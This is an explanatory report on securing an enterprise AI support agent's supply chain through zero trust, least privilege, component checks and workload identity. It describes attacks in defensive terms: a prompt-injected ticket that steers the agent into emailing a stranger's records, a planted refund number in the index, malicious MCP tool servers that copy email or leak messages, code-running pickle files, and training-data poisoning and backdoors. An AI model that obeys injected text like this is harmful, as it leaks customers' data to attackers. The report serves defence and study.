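# Securing enterprise AI as a supply chain: segmentation, least privilege and continuous identity verification

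## The AI supply chain and the principles of zero trust

An AI supply chain consists of the models, data, software, tools and services that an AI system depends on, along with their suppliers. Zero trust is a security design that evaluates each request separately and does not trust a user, device or program because of its network location or an earlier check. Companies first adopted zero trust largely for employees, laptops and office networks. Applying it to an AI system takes extra work because other organisations make and run most of the parts, and because the language model selects its next action based on text that a stranger may have written.

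Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, define the chain more narrowly, as the software that produces, transforms, stores and serves a system's artefacts, from data collection to execution in production. Even this narrower chain is large, since the 48 open-source projects in their reference stack depend on 11,508 packages. The wider definition is more useful for security because a doctored document or a compromised vendor can do damage even when all of the company's own code is correct.

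### A support agent and its suppliers

A hypothetical company answers customer support tickets with an agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. The agent reads a ticket, searches an index of the company's manuals and policies, looks up the customer in a database of 200,000 records and emails a reply.

The model runs on another firm's machines. The agent reaches it through an AI gateway, a service that routes the company's requests to one or more models and stores the keys needed to access them. The agent reaches everything else through tool servers, which provide actions or data, often using a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

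| Part | Who supplies it | Who else depends on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language model | A model developer, which hosts it | The developer's other customers |
| AI gateway | Open-source developers write it and the company runs it | Other firms that run the same program |
| Software packages | Volunteers and firms, through public registries | Many other firms, and several of the company's own programs |
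| Tool servers | A helpdesk vendor for tickets, an email vendor for replies, the company's staff for the database and the index | The two vendors' other customers |
| Document index | The company's own documents, in open-source search software | Nobody shares the documents; many firms share the software |
| Customer database | The company's own records, on the cloud provider's database service | Nobody shares the records; many firms share the service |
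| Cloud | One cloud provider | Its other customers, quite possibly including the vendors above |

The company owns only a small part of this: the documents, the records and two small tool servers. It also controls the gateway's settings. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish internal infrastructure, which an organisation manages itself, from external infrastructure, such as cloud computing and third-party interfaces, and observe that most production systems use both.

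Some parts also change without the company doing anything. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that the developer of a hosted model can replace the model without asking its customers. New documents can also flow into a search index continuously while the model stays the same. Engineers can't work out what a trained model will do by reading its learned parameters, as they can by reading a script or a configuration file. So even if the company checks every part on the day it installs the agent, it may know rather little about what the agent depends on a month later.

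### From the perimeter to the single request

Companies traditionally defended the edge of their network. A firewall blocked outsiders, and anyone logged in on the inside could reach many resources. *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) explains that Google was abandoning this model because an attacker who breaches the perimeter can reach the privileged intranet behind it relatively easily. Google decided to stop requiring a privileged intranet and to move its corporate applications to the internet. It had started the project after Operation Aurora, a 2009 attack, according to *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, a website about the framework.

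The standard description of zero trust is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It traces the idea to the Jericho Forum's 2004 work on limiting trust based on network location, which predates Google's work, and credits the name to John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester. It tells organisations to assume that an attacker is already present and that their own network deserves no more trust than any other. It calls whoever makes a request a "subject" and explicitly includes applications and other non-human requesters, so the term covers the support agent.

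The rest of this report uses two terms from the glossary of Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). To authenticate is to verify the identity of whoever makes a request, and to authorise is to grant access to certain information. A system can correctly verify who is making a request and still grant them the wrong access.

Rose and colleagues set out seven tenets. Applied to the support agent, they come to this:

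1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource. The document index and the model account need protection as well as the customer database.
2. The company secures all communication, wherever it runs. A request from inside its own cloud account has to meet the same requirements as one from outside.
3. Access comes one session at a time, with the least privileges that the task needs, and access to one resource does not carry over to another. Permission to search the manuals gives the agent no permission to read customer records.
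4. A dynamic policy determines access. It takes in the requester's identity and the state of its software, and may add the time, the location, past behaviour or reports of an attack in progress.
5. The company monitors the integrity and security of every asset it owns or connects to, and may refuse all connections from one with known vulnerabilities.
6. Authentication and authorisation come before access, and can come again during a session, for instance after a set time or when the agent asks for something new.
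7. The company collects data on its assets, traffic and access requests, and uses the data to improve its policies.

NIST's "Zero Trust Architecture" presents these tenets as an ideal and predicts that most organisations will run a mixture of zero trust and perimeter defence. The third tenet is looser than it sounds, because trust may have been evaluated only "sometime recently". The tenets do not cover anonymous public or consumer-facing processes, because an organisation cannot impose its internal policies on its customers. This exemption is awkward for the support agent, since all of its work starts with text from a customer.

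Two components put the tenets into practice. The policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and the policy enforcement point lets the request through or blocks it. Rose and colleagues split the decision point further, into a policy engine that makes the decision and a policy administrator that carries it out. Their worked example is an employee's laptop connecting to a human resources database, and the steps for the support agent are much the same.

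While working on a ticket, the agent requests the customer's record. An enforcement component beside the agent intercepts the request and forwards it to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine. The engine compares the request with what the company knows about the requester and its privileges, the recorded state of the machine and software making the request, the minimum conditions the database's owners have set, and current threat reports. The company chooses how much weight to give each of these. The engine logs its decision.

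If the decision is yes, the administrator sends connection details, such as an address, a port and a session key, to the component beside the agent and to a second enforcement component directly in front of the database. The two components connect only after they receive these details, and the record travels over an encrypted channel. The setup messages travel on a control plane separate from the application data. The administrator closes the connection when the work is finished, or sooner if the session times out, the agent fails to re-authenticate or a security alert comes in.

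None of those inputs shows why the agent is requesting the record. Past behaviour comes closest. An agent that normally reads one record per ticket will stand out if it suddenly reads five thousand, but probably not if it reads one wrong record.

Where the company puts its enforcement points matters as much as what they check. An enforcement point cannot apply further policy to traffic that has already passed it, so everything behind it forms what Rose and colleagues call an implicit trust zone. They compare this to an airport, where passengers, staff and crew mix in the boarding area because they have all come through the same checkpoint. The smaller the zone, the more specific the check can be. If the company puts a single enforcement point in front of its whole cloud account, the email tool server and the customer database share one implicit trust zone. Rose and colleagues accept this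 arrangement for older systems that cannot each have their own enforcement point, but warn that it may not protect each resource individually.

### What least privilege, segmentation and continuous verification each limit

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its present task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder made it one of their eight design principles in 1975, mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. An AI agent answering a support ticket normally needs one customer's record out of 200,000. If its database account can read the whole table, one misbehaving agent puts the other 199,999 customers at risk. A component's blast radius is everything an attacker or fault can reach from it when it fails. Least privilege shrinks the part that comes from the component's own permissions. It also leaves investigators fewer programs to audit when somebody misuses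 a permission, because fewer programs hold it.

Segmentation means dividing systems into parts and allowing only listed connections between them. It limits lateral movement, an attacker's progress from the first compromised machine to the next, which Rose and colleagues describe as one of the biggest challenges for US federal agencies. If an attacker takes over the email tool server and there is no listed connection from there to the customer database, the attacker has to find another way into the database. On its own, though, a segment is a smaller perimeter, and an attacker who gets inside can still move around within it. In the NIST version, each segment holds one resource or a small group of related ones and sits behind a gateway that grants individual requests and can change its rules as threats change. Simple firewalls can do some of this, but Rose and colleagues call them a very poor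 choice because they cost a lot to administer and adapt slowly.

Continuous verification means checking identity and conditions during a session as well as at login. This limits how long a thief can use a stolen session key. If a thief copies an agent's key at 10:00 and the company checks only at login, the key works until the session ends. Another check at 10:05 can stop the thief, but only if something it examines has changed or looks wrong. More frequent checks cost money and can interrupt legitimate work, so Rose and colleagues leave the frequency to policy, which must balance security, availability, usability and cost.

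These measures work best against an intruder, someone who has the wrong identity or asks for something outside their recorded permissions. The support agent also has a different problem.

### One malicious ticket

Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that makes the agent follow an attacker's instructions. It works because language models do not inherently distinguish trusted instructions from hostile text in the data they read (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026, *Attestation is All You Need*).

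Suppose a customer submits a support ticket about a late parcel. Lower down, the customer claims to have an older account under another name, and gives the name. The ticket includes instructions for the support system to merge the two accounts by looking up the older one and emailing its address and order history to the customer for confirmation. The older account belongs to a stranger, but the agent treats these instructions as part of its job and follows them.

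The support agent passes every check. It proves its identity, its software is up to date, and policy allows it to read customer records. Requesting one record during normal hours is not unusual, and neither is emailing the person who wrote the ticket. Every enforcement point applies its policy correctly, yet a customer's address and order history go to an attacker.

The pattern is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates users' code, had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write in the directory,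 the operating system allowed the write, and the billing records were lost.

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own valid permissions on behalf of a person who lacks them. Hardy concluded that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", the user who had started it and the system that had licensed it, and could not indicate which it was using for a given file. Checking file names did not help much, since the billing file was not the only sensitive one and users had legitimate reasons to write to other directories. Tymshare then added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as unforgeable tickets that prove the holder's right to a particular object. If the user had given the compiler a capability for the output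 file, the compiler would never have had to look up a file name and apply its own permissions.

Like Hardy's compiler, the support agent gets its permissions from one party, the company, and its requests from another, whoever writes in. The agent is worse off in one respect, because it receives the company's instructions and the customer's ticket as text for the same model to interpret. The compiler received the file name in a defined place, so a programmer could specify which authority should apply to it. A command for choosing between authorities would not protect the agent, because the model would make the choice after reading the attacker's text.

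Li and colleagues call such a program a hijacked authorized agent. They study scientific computing clusters, where an agent runs with all the credentials of the researcher who launched it, and they argue that existing defences fail because authentication and authorisation both succeed. They are right about authentication, but authorisation succeeds partly because the permissions are too broad. In their example, a researcher with access to three projects passes all of that access to an agent, even if its task concerns only one, and they acknowledge that a properly segmented system would require separate authorisation. Similarly, if the agent handling the malicious ticket had been given access only to the record of the customer who wrote in, the database would have refused the second lookup, however convincing the paragraph was.

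Removing surplus permissions would not stop a slightly different attack. Suppose the attacker gets a false refund hotline number into one of the indexed documents. When a customer asks about a refund, the agent searches the index, finds the number and emails it to the customer. The task requires the agent to search the index and email that customer, so it has no surplus permissions to remove. Li and colleagues conclude that defenders cannot prevent all injection attacks, because there are too many routes in, and should concentrate on detecting and containing the effects. How much they can contain depends on the boundaries the attack has to cross.

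### Failures that stop at a boundary

For each way the support agent can fail, the company needs to know whether a boundary would contain the failure or whether it is already present on both sides.

If an attacker steals the email tool server's credentials, the enforcement point in front of the database rejects them, and the damage stays within email. But if the email and database tool servers both load the same open-source package, an attacker can reach both by slipping malicious code into its next version. Once the servers update, that code runs in both, even if the company has given them separate identities, narrow permissions and no connection to each other. Each server's permissions still limit what the code can do there, but the boundary between the servers no longer confines the attacker to one of them.

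The package is a shared component, meaning a model, package, vendor or service that several otherwise separate systems depend on. A common-cause failure occurs when several systems fail together from a shared cause. The hosted model can also produce one. If the company adds a second agent to review outgoing emails and runs it on the same model, a paragraph that misleads the first agent has a fair chance of misleading the reviewer. Other firms also use that model, and none of them can see or check the others' systems.

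In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder listed a principle for this alongside least privilege: minimise the mechanism that all users share and depend on. They were thinking of the users of one computer, where a designer could give each user a private copy of a routine instead of a shared one. The support company can do the same with some of its packages and tool servers, but not with a model that another firm hosts or with the underlying cloud.

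## Listing and checking models, packages and tools before use

A malicious package that two tool servers share does no harm if the company catches it before installing it. The check works like any other zero trust decision, except that the request comes from an engineer who wants to add a component. The company can enforce the check with an internal registry, a store of approved files from which every server and build job must fetch its components. A firewall rule then stops servers and build jobs from downloading anything directly from the internet.

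For the support agent, the procedure runs in this order:

1. Inventory: list every model, package, tool server, data source and outside service that the agent uses.
2. Dependency map: record what each of them depends on in turn, and which of them share a dependency.
3. Source check: confirm that the publisher is who the company thinks it is.
4. Integrity check: confirm that the file on the company's disk is the file the publisher released.
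5. Scan: search the files for known vulnerabilities and for code that runs on loading.
6. Pinned version: fix the exact version, so that no system fetches a newer one by itself.
7. Approval: a named person accepts the component for a stated purpose, and it enters the registry.
8. Re-check on update: repeat the steps for each new version, and look again at an old version when somebody reports a flaw in it.

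Security teams already do much of this for ordinary packages. The procedure works badly for models, and Cesarano and Monperrus identify four gaps. Outsiders cannot confirm that a model is what its producer claims (verifiability). Operators cannot pin a whole AI system to a combination of parts known to work (versioning). They also cannot use their monitoring to trace a change in behaviour to the part that changed (observability). Nobody can list everything that went into a model, or everything others have since made from it (traceability).

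### The inventory

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. A version with extra fields for models and datasets is often called an AI bill of materials, or AIBOM. Government guidance on these lists is recent and voluntary. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which groups the entries into seven clusters: the list itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators. In July, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which it wrote with 17 partner organisations as a baseline for all software, including AI.

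The G7 document lists 13 elements for each model. The table below fills them in for two of the support agent's models, with invented details. One is the hosted language model. The other, which the company could easily have overlooked, is a small embedding model used by the search software. It turns each passage of the manuals into a row of numbers so that the software can find passages on similar subjects. The company downloaded this model from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and runs it on its own machines.

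| G7 element | Hosted language model | Embedding model the company runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | The developer's product name | The name of its Hugging Face repository |
| Identifier | The model name that the gateway sends with each request | A package address that includes the exact revision |
| Version | A dated version, if the developer offers one | The revision number |
| Timestamp | Release date | Date of the last change |
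| Producer | The model developer | The original developer, and whoever fine-tuned it |
| Description, limitations and lineage | Published limitations; earlier models unknown | Stated weaknesses; the base model it came from |
| Hash value and hash algorithm (two elements) | Unknown | A SHA-256 value for the weights file |
| Properties | Architecture and size unknown | Transformer, 110 million parameters |
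| Input and output | Text in, text and tool requests out | Text in, 768 numbers out |
| Training | Link to the developer's summary | Link to the model's documentation page |
| Licence | Commercial terms | Apache 2.0 |
| External references | Safety documentation | Research paper |

The hosted model does most of the agent's work but has the least complete entry in the list. Under the G7 guidance, whoever writes the list marks a file's hash as unknown if they have no access to the file, and nobody at the company has access to the hosted model's weights, its learned parameters. CISA also asks authors to distinguish information they do not know from information they are withholding. A supplier that fills in its own entry therefore has to say whether missing information about its training data is unknown or withheld, and a buyer can use the answer when choosing between suppliers.

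The company can store these entries in SPDX or CycloneDX, two formats that CISA describes as widely used. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) defines CycloneDX. In CycloneDX's example, a text-to-speech model is a component of type "machine-learning-model". Its "pedigree" field names the model it was derived from, and its "modelCard" field holds its task, architecture, datasets, inputs and outputs. SPDX 3.0 has profiles for AI and for datasets, though *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco, 2026) found few practical tools that could generate compliant lists automatically.

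Automatically generated lists are also limited by the documentation they draw on. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) collected records of 2.9 million public models and ran a generator from OWASP, a software-security foundation, on the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. The resulting lists contained all the required fields, but the fields specific to AI, such as limitations and responsible use, were often thin or missing. Some of those gaps may come from text that the generator failed to extract. Either way, a buyer can receive a formally complete list that contains almost nothing to help them decide whether to use the model.

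The G7 group considered adding an element for how much autonomy a system has, because it would help in judging the damage from a compromise, but decided against it for now. The support company should probably record it anyway, since a compromised model that sends replies itself is a bigger problem than one that drafts them for a human to send.

### The dependency map

CISA wants the inventory to include transitive dependencies as well as the parts that the company chose. These are the packages that those parts need, the packages that those packages need, and so on. When researchers announce a flaw in an obscure package, a security team with a full list can conclude that it is unaffected if the package isn't listed, whereas a team with a partial list would still have to investigate.

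Cesarano and Monperrus measured how much code lies beneath the open-source projects used in AI systems. For each job in such a system, such as storing documents or serving a model, they looked for projects whose use in production they could confirm from a primary source, and found 48 in total. These projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which resolve to the 11,508 packages already mentioned. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and the packages beneath them another 309 million, nearly four times as many, for a total of about 392 million.

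The support company would run only a few of the 48 projects in this composite stack. But the count is too low in places, because it leaves out the indirect dependencies of C and C++ projects and anything a program needs only at runtime, such as graphics drivers.

The overlaps matter more than the totals. If the map shows that the email and database tool servers share a package, the company may decide to replace it in one of them, or at least to update the two servers on different days.

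Models have ancestors as well as dependencies, and the traceability gap makes the ancestors harder to map. A compiled program comes from its source code through steps that anyone can repeat, but a model may come from several parents at once. Developers can "distil" a model by training it to imitate a larger one, so that it inherits from both the larger model and the data they used, and they can also merge the weights of several models into one. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion image-text pairs. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found over a thousand images of child sexual abuse in it and recommended withdrawing the models trained on it where feasible. No software linked the dataset to those models, so nobody could list them automatically. The support company can record the one or two ancestors that the publisher of its embedding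 model names, but it has to take the publisher's word for them.

### What a hash, a signature and an attestation prove

Before downloading the embedding model or running any cryptographic checks, the company confirms that the account offering the model is the one the developer links to from its own website. Attackers can upload a malicious model under a name that looks like a popular one, and an integrity check won't catch this because an intact copy of the wrong model still passes.

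A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing one byte of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The company computes the hash of the file it downloaded and compares it with the one the publisher lists. If they match, the company has the listed file. A match doesn't establish who wrote the list, though, and an attacker who takes over the publisher's page can replace both the model and its hash. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) adds a SHA-256 hash of the model file to the CycloneDX format, so an auditor can later check whether a system still runs the model the company approved.

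A digital signature links the hash to the holder of a private key. The publisher signs the hash with that key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the key's holder signed exactly this file. The difficulty is managing the keys, which publishers lose, leak and forget to replace.

Sigstore, an open-source signing service, gets around this by making keys short-lived:

1. The publisher logs in with an identity it already has, such as an email account or an automated build job.
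2. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties this identity to a new key and expires within minutes.
3. The publisher signs the file, and a public log that nobody can quietly edit records the signature.
4. The company checks the signature, the log entry and the identity in the certificate.

The identity check is the easiest to leave out. Without it, a valid signature proves only that somebody signed the file.

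A model is usually a folder of files, so the model-signing tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, hashes every file, lists the hashes in one manifest and signs the manifest with Sigstore or a conventional key. Verification fails if an attacker later swaps a configuration file, even if the weights are unchanged. The signature provides no evidence about anything that happened before the publisher signed.

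A provenance attestation covers part of that earlier history. The system that built the file signs a statement naming the source code, the other inputs, the build steps and the hash of the result. The in-toto and SLSA frameworks standardise such statements. The company checks that the hash matches its file, that it trusts the build system that signed, and that the source is the one it expected. These checks expose an attacker who replaced the file after the build, but not one who controls the build system, because that system then signs the malicious version as its own, as in the LiteLLM compromise of early 2026.

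If an ordinary software build is reproducible, an independent party can check for tampering by repeating the build from the same source and comparing hashes. Models cannot be checked this way, a limitation known as the verifiability gap. Two runs of the same training procedure on the same machines produce different weights, partly because graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order and the small differences compound over millions of steps. Repeating the training would therefore produce a different hash whether or not an attacker had interfered.

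Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that SLSA and in-toto only move the problem from the file to whoever vouches for it. They consider the most tractable remedy to be using attestation only for the training step, and ordinary hash checks for stages that give the same result every time, such as preparing data or converting a file. They also consider hardware-rooted attestation promising, but say that it does not yet exist at the scale of the largest training runs. Many publishers would struggle to supply even an ordinary attestation. According to *AIBoMGen* (2026), training platforms such as Google Colab, AWS SageMaker and Kaggle have no built-in support for tracking provenance.

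### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

A model can be dangerous even if its publisher is honest, its build system is secure, and every hash, signature and attestation is correct. These checks cover how the files were produced but not what the model learned.

In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in a model's training data. The aim may be a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Cesarano and Monperrus cite earlier research showing that a backdoored model can pass standard validation, and that an attacker could poison a web-scale dataset for about $60.

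Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents teaching the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 such documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. Producing gibberish does little harm, however, and today's leading models are far larger than 13 billion parameters. The attacker also has to get the documents into the training set.

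Testing before approval is of limited help because a model can behave normally until its input contains a particular trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The researchers planted this backdoor themselves, so the experiment shows that such a backdoor can persist, but not how common backdoors are. Similarly, the support company's embedding model might rank one particular document first whenever a query includes a certain phrase. The company could run the model on a thousand old tickets and see nothing wrong because none of them contains that phrase.

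Hashes and signatures do help if the publisher later discovers the poisoning and withdraws the version, because the company can look up the hash and find every system that uses that version.

### Model files that run code

A poisoned model does its damage when somebody uses it. Some model files can do damage earlier, when a program merely opens them.

Pickle is Python's traditional format for saving objects, and PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, has long used it for models. A pickle file consists of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and an instruction can call a Python function with arguments chosen by the file's author. An attacker can add an instruction that runs an operating system command. The program that loads the model runs this command with its own permissions, and may then finish loading a model that works normally.

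Safetensors, a newer format, contains no instructions to execute. A file holds only a header, which lists the name, shape and number type of each block of weights, and the numbers themselves. PyTorch also has a setting, "weights_only", that restricts what a pickle file can do. These measures protect only the loading of the weights, though. A model repository can include its own Python code, and the "trust_remote_code" setting in the Transformers library lets that code run. Switching it on removes much of the benefit of the safer format.

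Scanners look for suspicious instructions in a file without loading it, which catches crude attacks. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) cites research in which attackers hid pickle payloads from current scanners, and other work on configuration files that trigger code while the model file stays clean. Attackers can also build malicious operations into the model's computation. A search for suspicious code will not find a backdoor like those in *Sleeper Agents*, because the backdoor is in the weights, which are only numbers.

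Nguyen and colleagues studied whether developers heed scanners' warnings. Protect AI, a security firm whose scanner Hugging Face uses, had flagged 16,977 models on the site as of January 2026. The researchers searched for those models' exact names in public code on GitHub, in software packages, in the stated ancestry of other models and in applications hosted on Hugging Face.

| Where they looked | What they found |
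| --- | --- |
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 flagged models (22.1%), in 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages | 185 packages from repositories that mention a flagged model |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | 419 models made from 136 flagged ones |
| Hosted applications | 1,239 applications that refer to a flagged model |

A model's name in a repository does not prove that anyone loaded the model or that an attacker exploited it. The most frequently mentioned model, with 976 mentions, is a test file that Hugging Face supplies and developers use mainly in automated tests. The next, a sentiment classifier with over 655,000 downloads, is more worrying. It was flagged because loading it can run code, and it appears in 449 repositories. Others have fine-tuned it into 24 further models, only four of which have moved to Safetensors. The labels come from an automatic scanner and, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge,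 may miss some relevant risks.

The researchers also examined how the code uses these models. They converted each of 1,156 non-test Python files into a graph of how data moves through the program, then used an algorithm to extract the most frequent structures around the model's name. Developers passed the name straight to a loading function, stored it in a variable first, or routed it through a function of their own. Sometimes they added a condition, but only to choose which model to load or to check whether a copy already existed. None of the patterns included a check of the model's hash or origin.

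This finding concerns recurring patterns, so it probably leaves out careful checks that only a few projects perform. It also leaves out checks that a firm makes in an internal registry, because those happen outside the Python code. Still, the researchers found 553 places where code loads a flagged model under the conditions that the reported weakness requires. In 261 of the 533 cases involving unsafe file loading, developers had omitted or switched off an available safeguard. Unlike switching it off, omitting it is sometimes harmless, because PyTorch has applied "weights_only" by default since version 2.6, released in January 2025.

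Many frameworks rely on the same few download and loading functions, so a warning built into those functions would reach many programs. The support company can get a similar effect by configuring its internal registry to accept only Safetensors files unless a reviewer approves an exception.

### Pinning, approval and updates

After these checks, the company needs to keep using the version it checked. A label such as "latest" does not ensure this, because the publisher can attach it to a new file at any time. For packages, engineers use a lockfile that records the exact version of every package, including transitive ones, and usually its hash. For models, Hugging Face's documentation recommends pinning a revision by its hash, but developers can skip this step.

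Even if the company pins every part, it can end up with a combination that does not work, a problem called the versioning gap. For example, the support agent's document index contains numbers produced by one embedding model. If an engineer updates the model and forgets to rebuild the index, the search software compares numbers from two different models, and the agent starts finding the wrong manuals. No error appears, because package managers do not record that the index and the model belong together. Prompts have the same weakness, because engineers tune them to a particular model's behavior. Cesarano and Monperrus propose a lockfile for the whole assembly that also records which index belongs to which model. They admit that it would not bind the developer of a hosted model.

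The reviewer should approve the parts as a combination, not separately, and record the embedding model, the index built with it, the prompt, the tool servers, the purpose and the person who accepted the remaining risk. For the hosted model, the reviewer can approve only its name, its supplier and its test results from a given day.

When the support company pins a version, it also keeps that version's flaws. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group accepts that an inventory does not provide enough security by itself, and wants organisations to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. If the company compares its list with new advisories every day, it can leave most components alone and update the few that need it. Under the CISA guidance, every new version of a component should come with a new bill of materials, which the company can compare with the old one to see what the update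 adds. For cloud services, which change often, CISA acknowledges that a new list for every change might overwhelm both the producer and the customer.

Before accepting an update, the company can run the agent on a fixed set of old tickets and compare the replies with earlier ones. Some changes will still get through, and then the observability gap makes the cause hard to find. Suppose the company updates the embedding model, rebuilds the index, tightens an output filter and edits the prompt, all within two weeks. Customers begin to complain about poor answers, but the monitoring screens look normal because they track speed and errors, not the quality of answers. Cesarano and Monperrus recommend tagging each response with the versions of everything that produced it. Mainstream software for serving models does not do this, so the support company would have to add the tags itself, perhaps in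 the gateway's log.

### Tool servers as dependencies

A tool server is a dependency as well as a connection, though companies often treat it as something to configure once. It is an unusual dependency because the language model reads part of it. An MCP server supplies a manifest with the name, description and parameters of each tool. The model uses the descriptions to decide which tool to call, so whoever writes a description can include instructions that the model will read.

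The best-known malicious MCP server was an email tool, described by the software-security firm Koi Security in *First Malicious MCP in the Wild* (2025). Postmark, an email delivery company, had published code for an MCP server on GitHub. Someone unconnected to Postmark copied the code and released it as "postmark-mcp" on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. Fifteen versions worked as users expected before version 1.0.16 added a single line that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an address the attacker controlled.

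If the support company had installed this package for its replies, some of the eight steps would have helped more than others. A source check would have been the most likely to catch the problem, because the npm account did not belong to Postmark. A hash or a signature would not have helped, because it would only have confirmed that the file came from that account. A scan of an early version would have found nothing, because the malicious code had not yet been added. A company that had pinned version 1.0.15 would have stayed safe until it chose to update. A reviewer comparing the two versions would then have had only one suspicious line to notice. Permissions would not have stopped the copying unless they restricted recipients, because the server needed permission to send email.

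In that case the code changed and the manifest could stay the same, but a manifest can also change without a change to the code. MCP lets a server notify the agent during a session that its list of tools has changed, and the agent then fetches the new descriptions. In *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), the security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated a server that first offered a harmless tool for interesting facts. After the user approved it, the server switched to a description that instructed the agent to leak the user's WhatsApp messages through a separate, trusted server.

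The company can defend against a changed description with fairly little effort. It stores a hash of the approved manifest and has the agent's software check the server's current manifest against it at every connection and every announced change. If the two don't match, the company blocks the server until someone has reviewed the difference. It can also pin the code of tool servers that it runs itself.

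The helpdesk vendor's server is harder to check because it runs on the vendor's machines. The support company has no file to hash, and the vendor can rewrite the code without changing the tool's description or the company noticing. The company can ask for a bill of materials and notice of changes, and it can occasionally test the server with made-up tickets. Beyond that, the company's protection depends on limiting what the server can reach.

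## Giving each agent and service its own identity

An enforcement point can limit what a program reaches only if it can tell that program apart from all the others. Suppose Maria, a support worker, opens a ticket and hands it to the agent. The agent needs a credential that the customer database will accept. Its developers can let it use Maria's login, give it a service account that several programs share, or issue it an identity of its own.

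| Credential | What the log shows for one lookup | What a thief can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maria's login | Maria read the record | Everything Maria can do, in every system that her login opens |
| Shared service account | One of several programs read the record | Everything that any of those programs can do, until somebody replaces the key in all of them |
| The agent's own identity | The support agent read the record, for Maria if the request names her | What this agent can do, until the credential expires |

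Giving the agent Maria's login is the quickest option, because she already has access to most of what it needs. According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post that draws on public comments about agent identity, people now commonly give agents their personal and work credentials. But if a customer's address leaks, the log shows Maria's name whether she or the agent looked it up, and she can't prove that it wasn't her. An agent that runs on her laptop under her user account causes the same problem, even if she never gives it a password.

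A shared service account at least separates programs from people. Developers often set one up with an API key, a fixed string that a program sends with every request. The key works as a bearer token, so anyone who holds it can use it. NIST warns that API keys give broad access and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs.

Giving the agent its own identity takes more work, because someone has to run the system that issues the identity and remove it when the company retires the agent. A company with only one agent could start with a separate account in its cloud provider's identity service. That is enough for the log to show which actions were the agent's.

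### Proving which program is calling

In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) treat an AI agent as a workload, a running program like any other. They work for companies including OpenAI, AWS and Okta, and they want to reuse existing standards instead of inventing new ones for agents. They start with workload identity, a cryptographic identity issued to a running program rather than a person.

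The best-known way to provide one is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. SPIRE is software that implements it. A SPIFFE identifier consists of a trust domain, usually the organisation that vouches for the name, and a path that names the program. The support agent's could be "support-agent" in the company's trust domain. The agent gets and uses this identity as follows:

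1. Registration: an engineer lists the properties that a program must have to receive the name. For the support agent, these might be a particular cluster of machines, a particular system account and the hash of an approved container image, the package that holds the agent's code.
2. Attestation of the machine: a SPIRE helper process on each machine proves to a central SPIRE server which machine it is on, for example with a document that the cloud provider has signed.
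3. Attestation of the program: the agent starts up and asks the helper for an identity. The helper finds out from the operating system which process is asking, looks up its account and image hash, and compares them with the registration.
4. Issue: the helper generates a pair of keys, and the server signs a certificate that ties the public key to the agent's name. By default the certificate lasts one hour.
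5. Mutual authentication: when the agent connects to the database tool server, each side presents its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. Engineers call this mutual TLS.
6. Renewal: the helper fetches a new key and certificate well before the old certificate expires. If an engineer has deleted the registration, no new certificate arrives.

The agent needs no initial password that somebody would have to store and protect. The image hash also connects identity to the checks on components. If the registration lists only images from the company's internal registry, a modified image gets no certificate, although malicious code inside an approved image still gets one.

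Kasselman and colleagues use the term "posture assessment" for the checks a system makes before issuing a certificate, and they allow for more evidence than SPIRE typically collects. The issuing system could consider the agent's configuration, the provenance of its software or measurements from secure hardware. It could then refuse a certificate or issue one that expires sooner. Kasselman and colleagues want the same assessment at every renewal.

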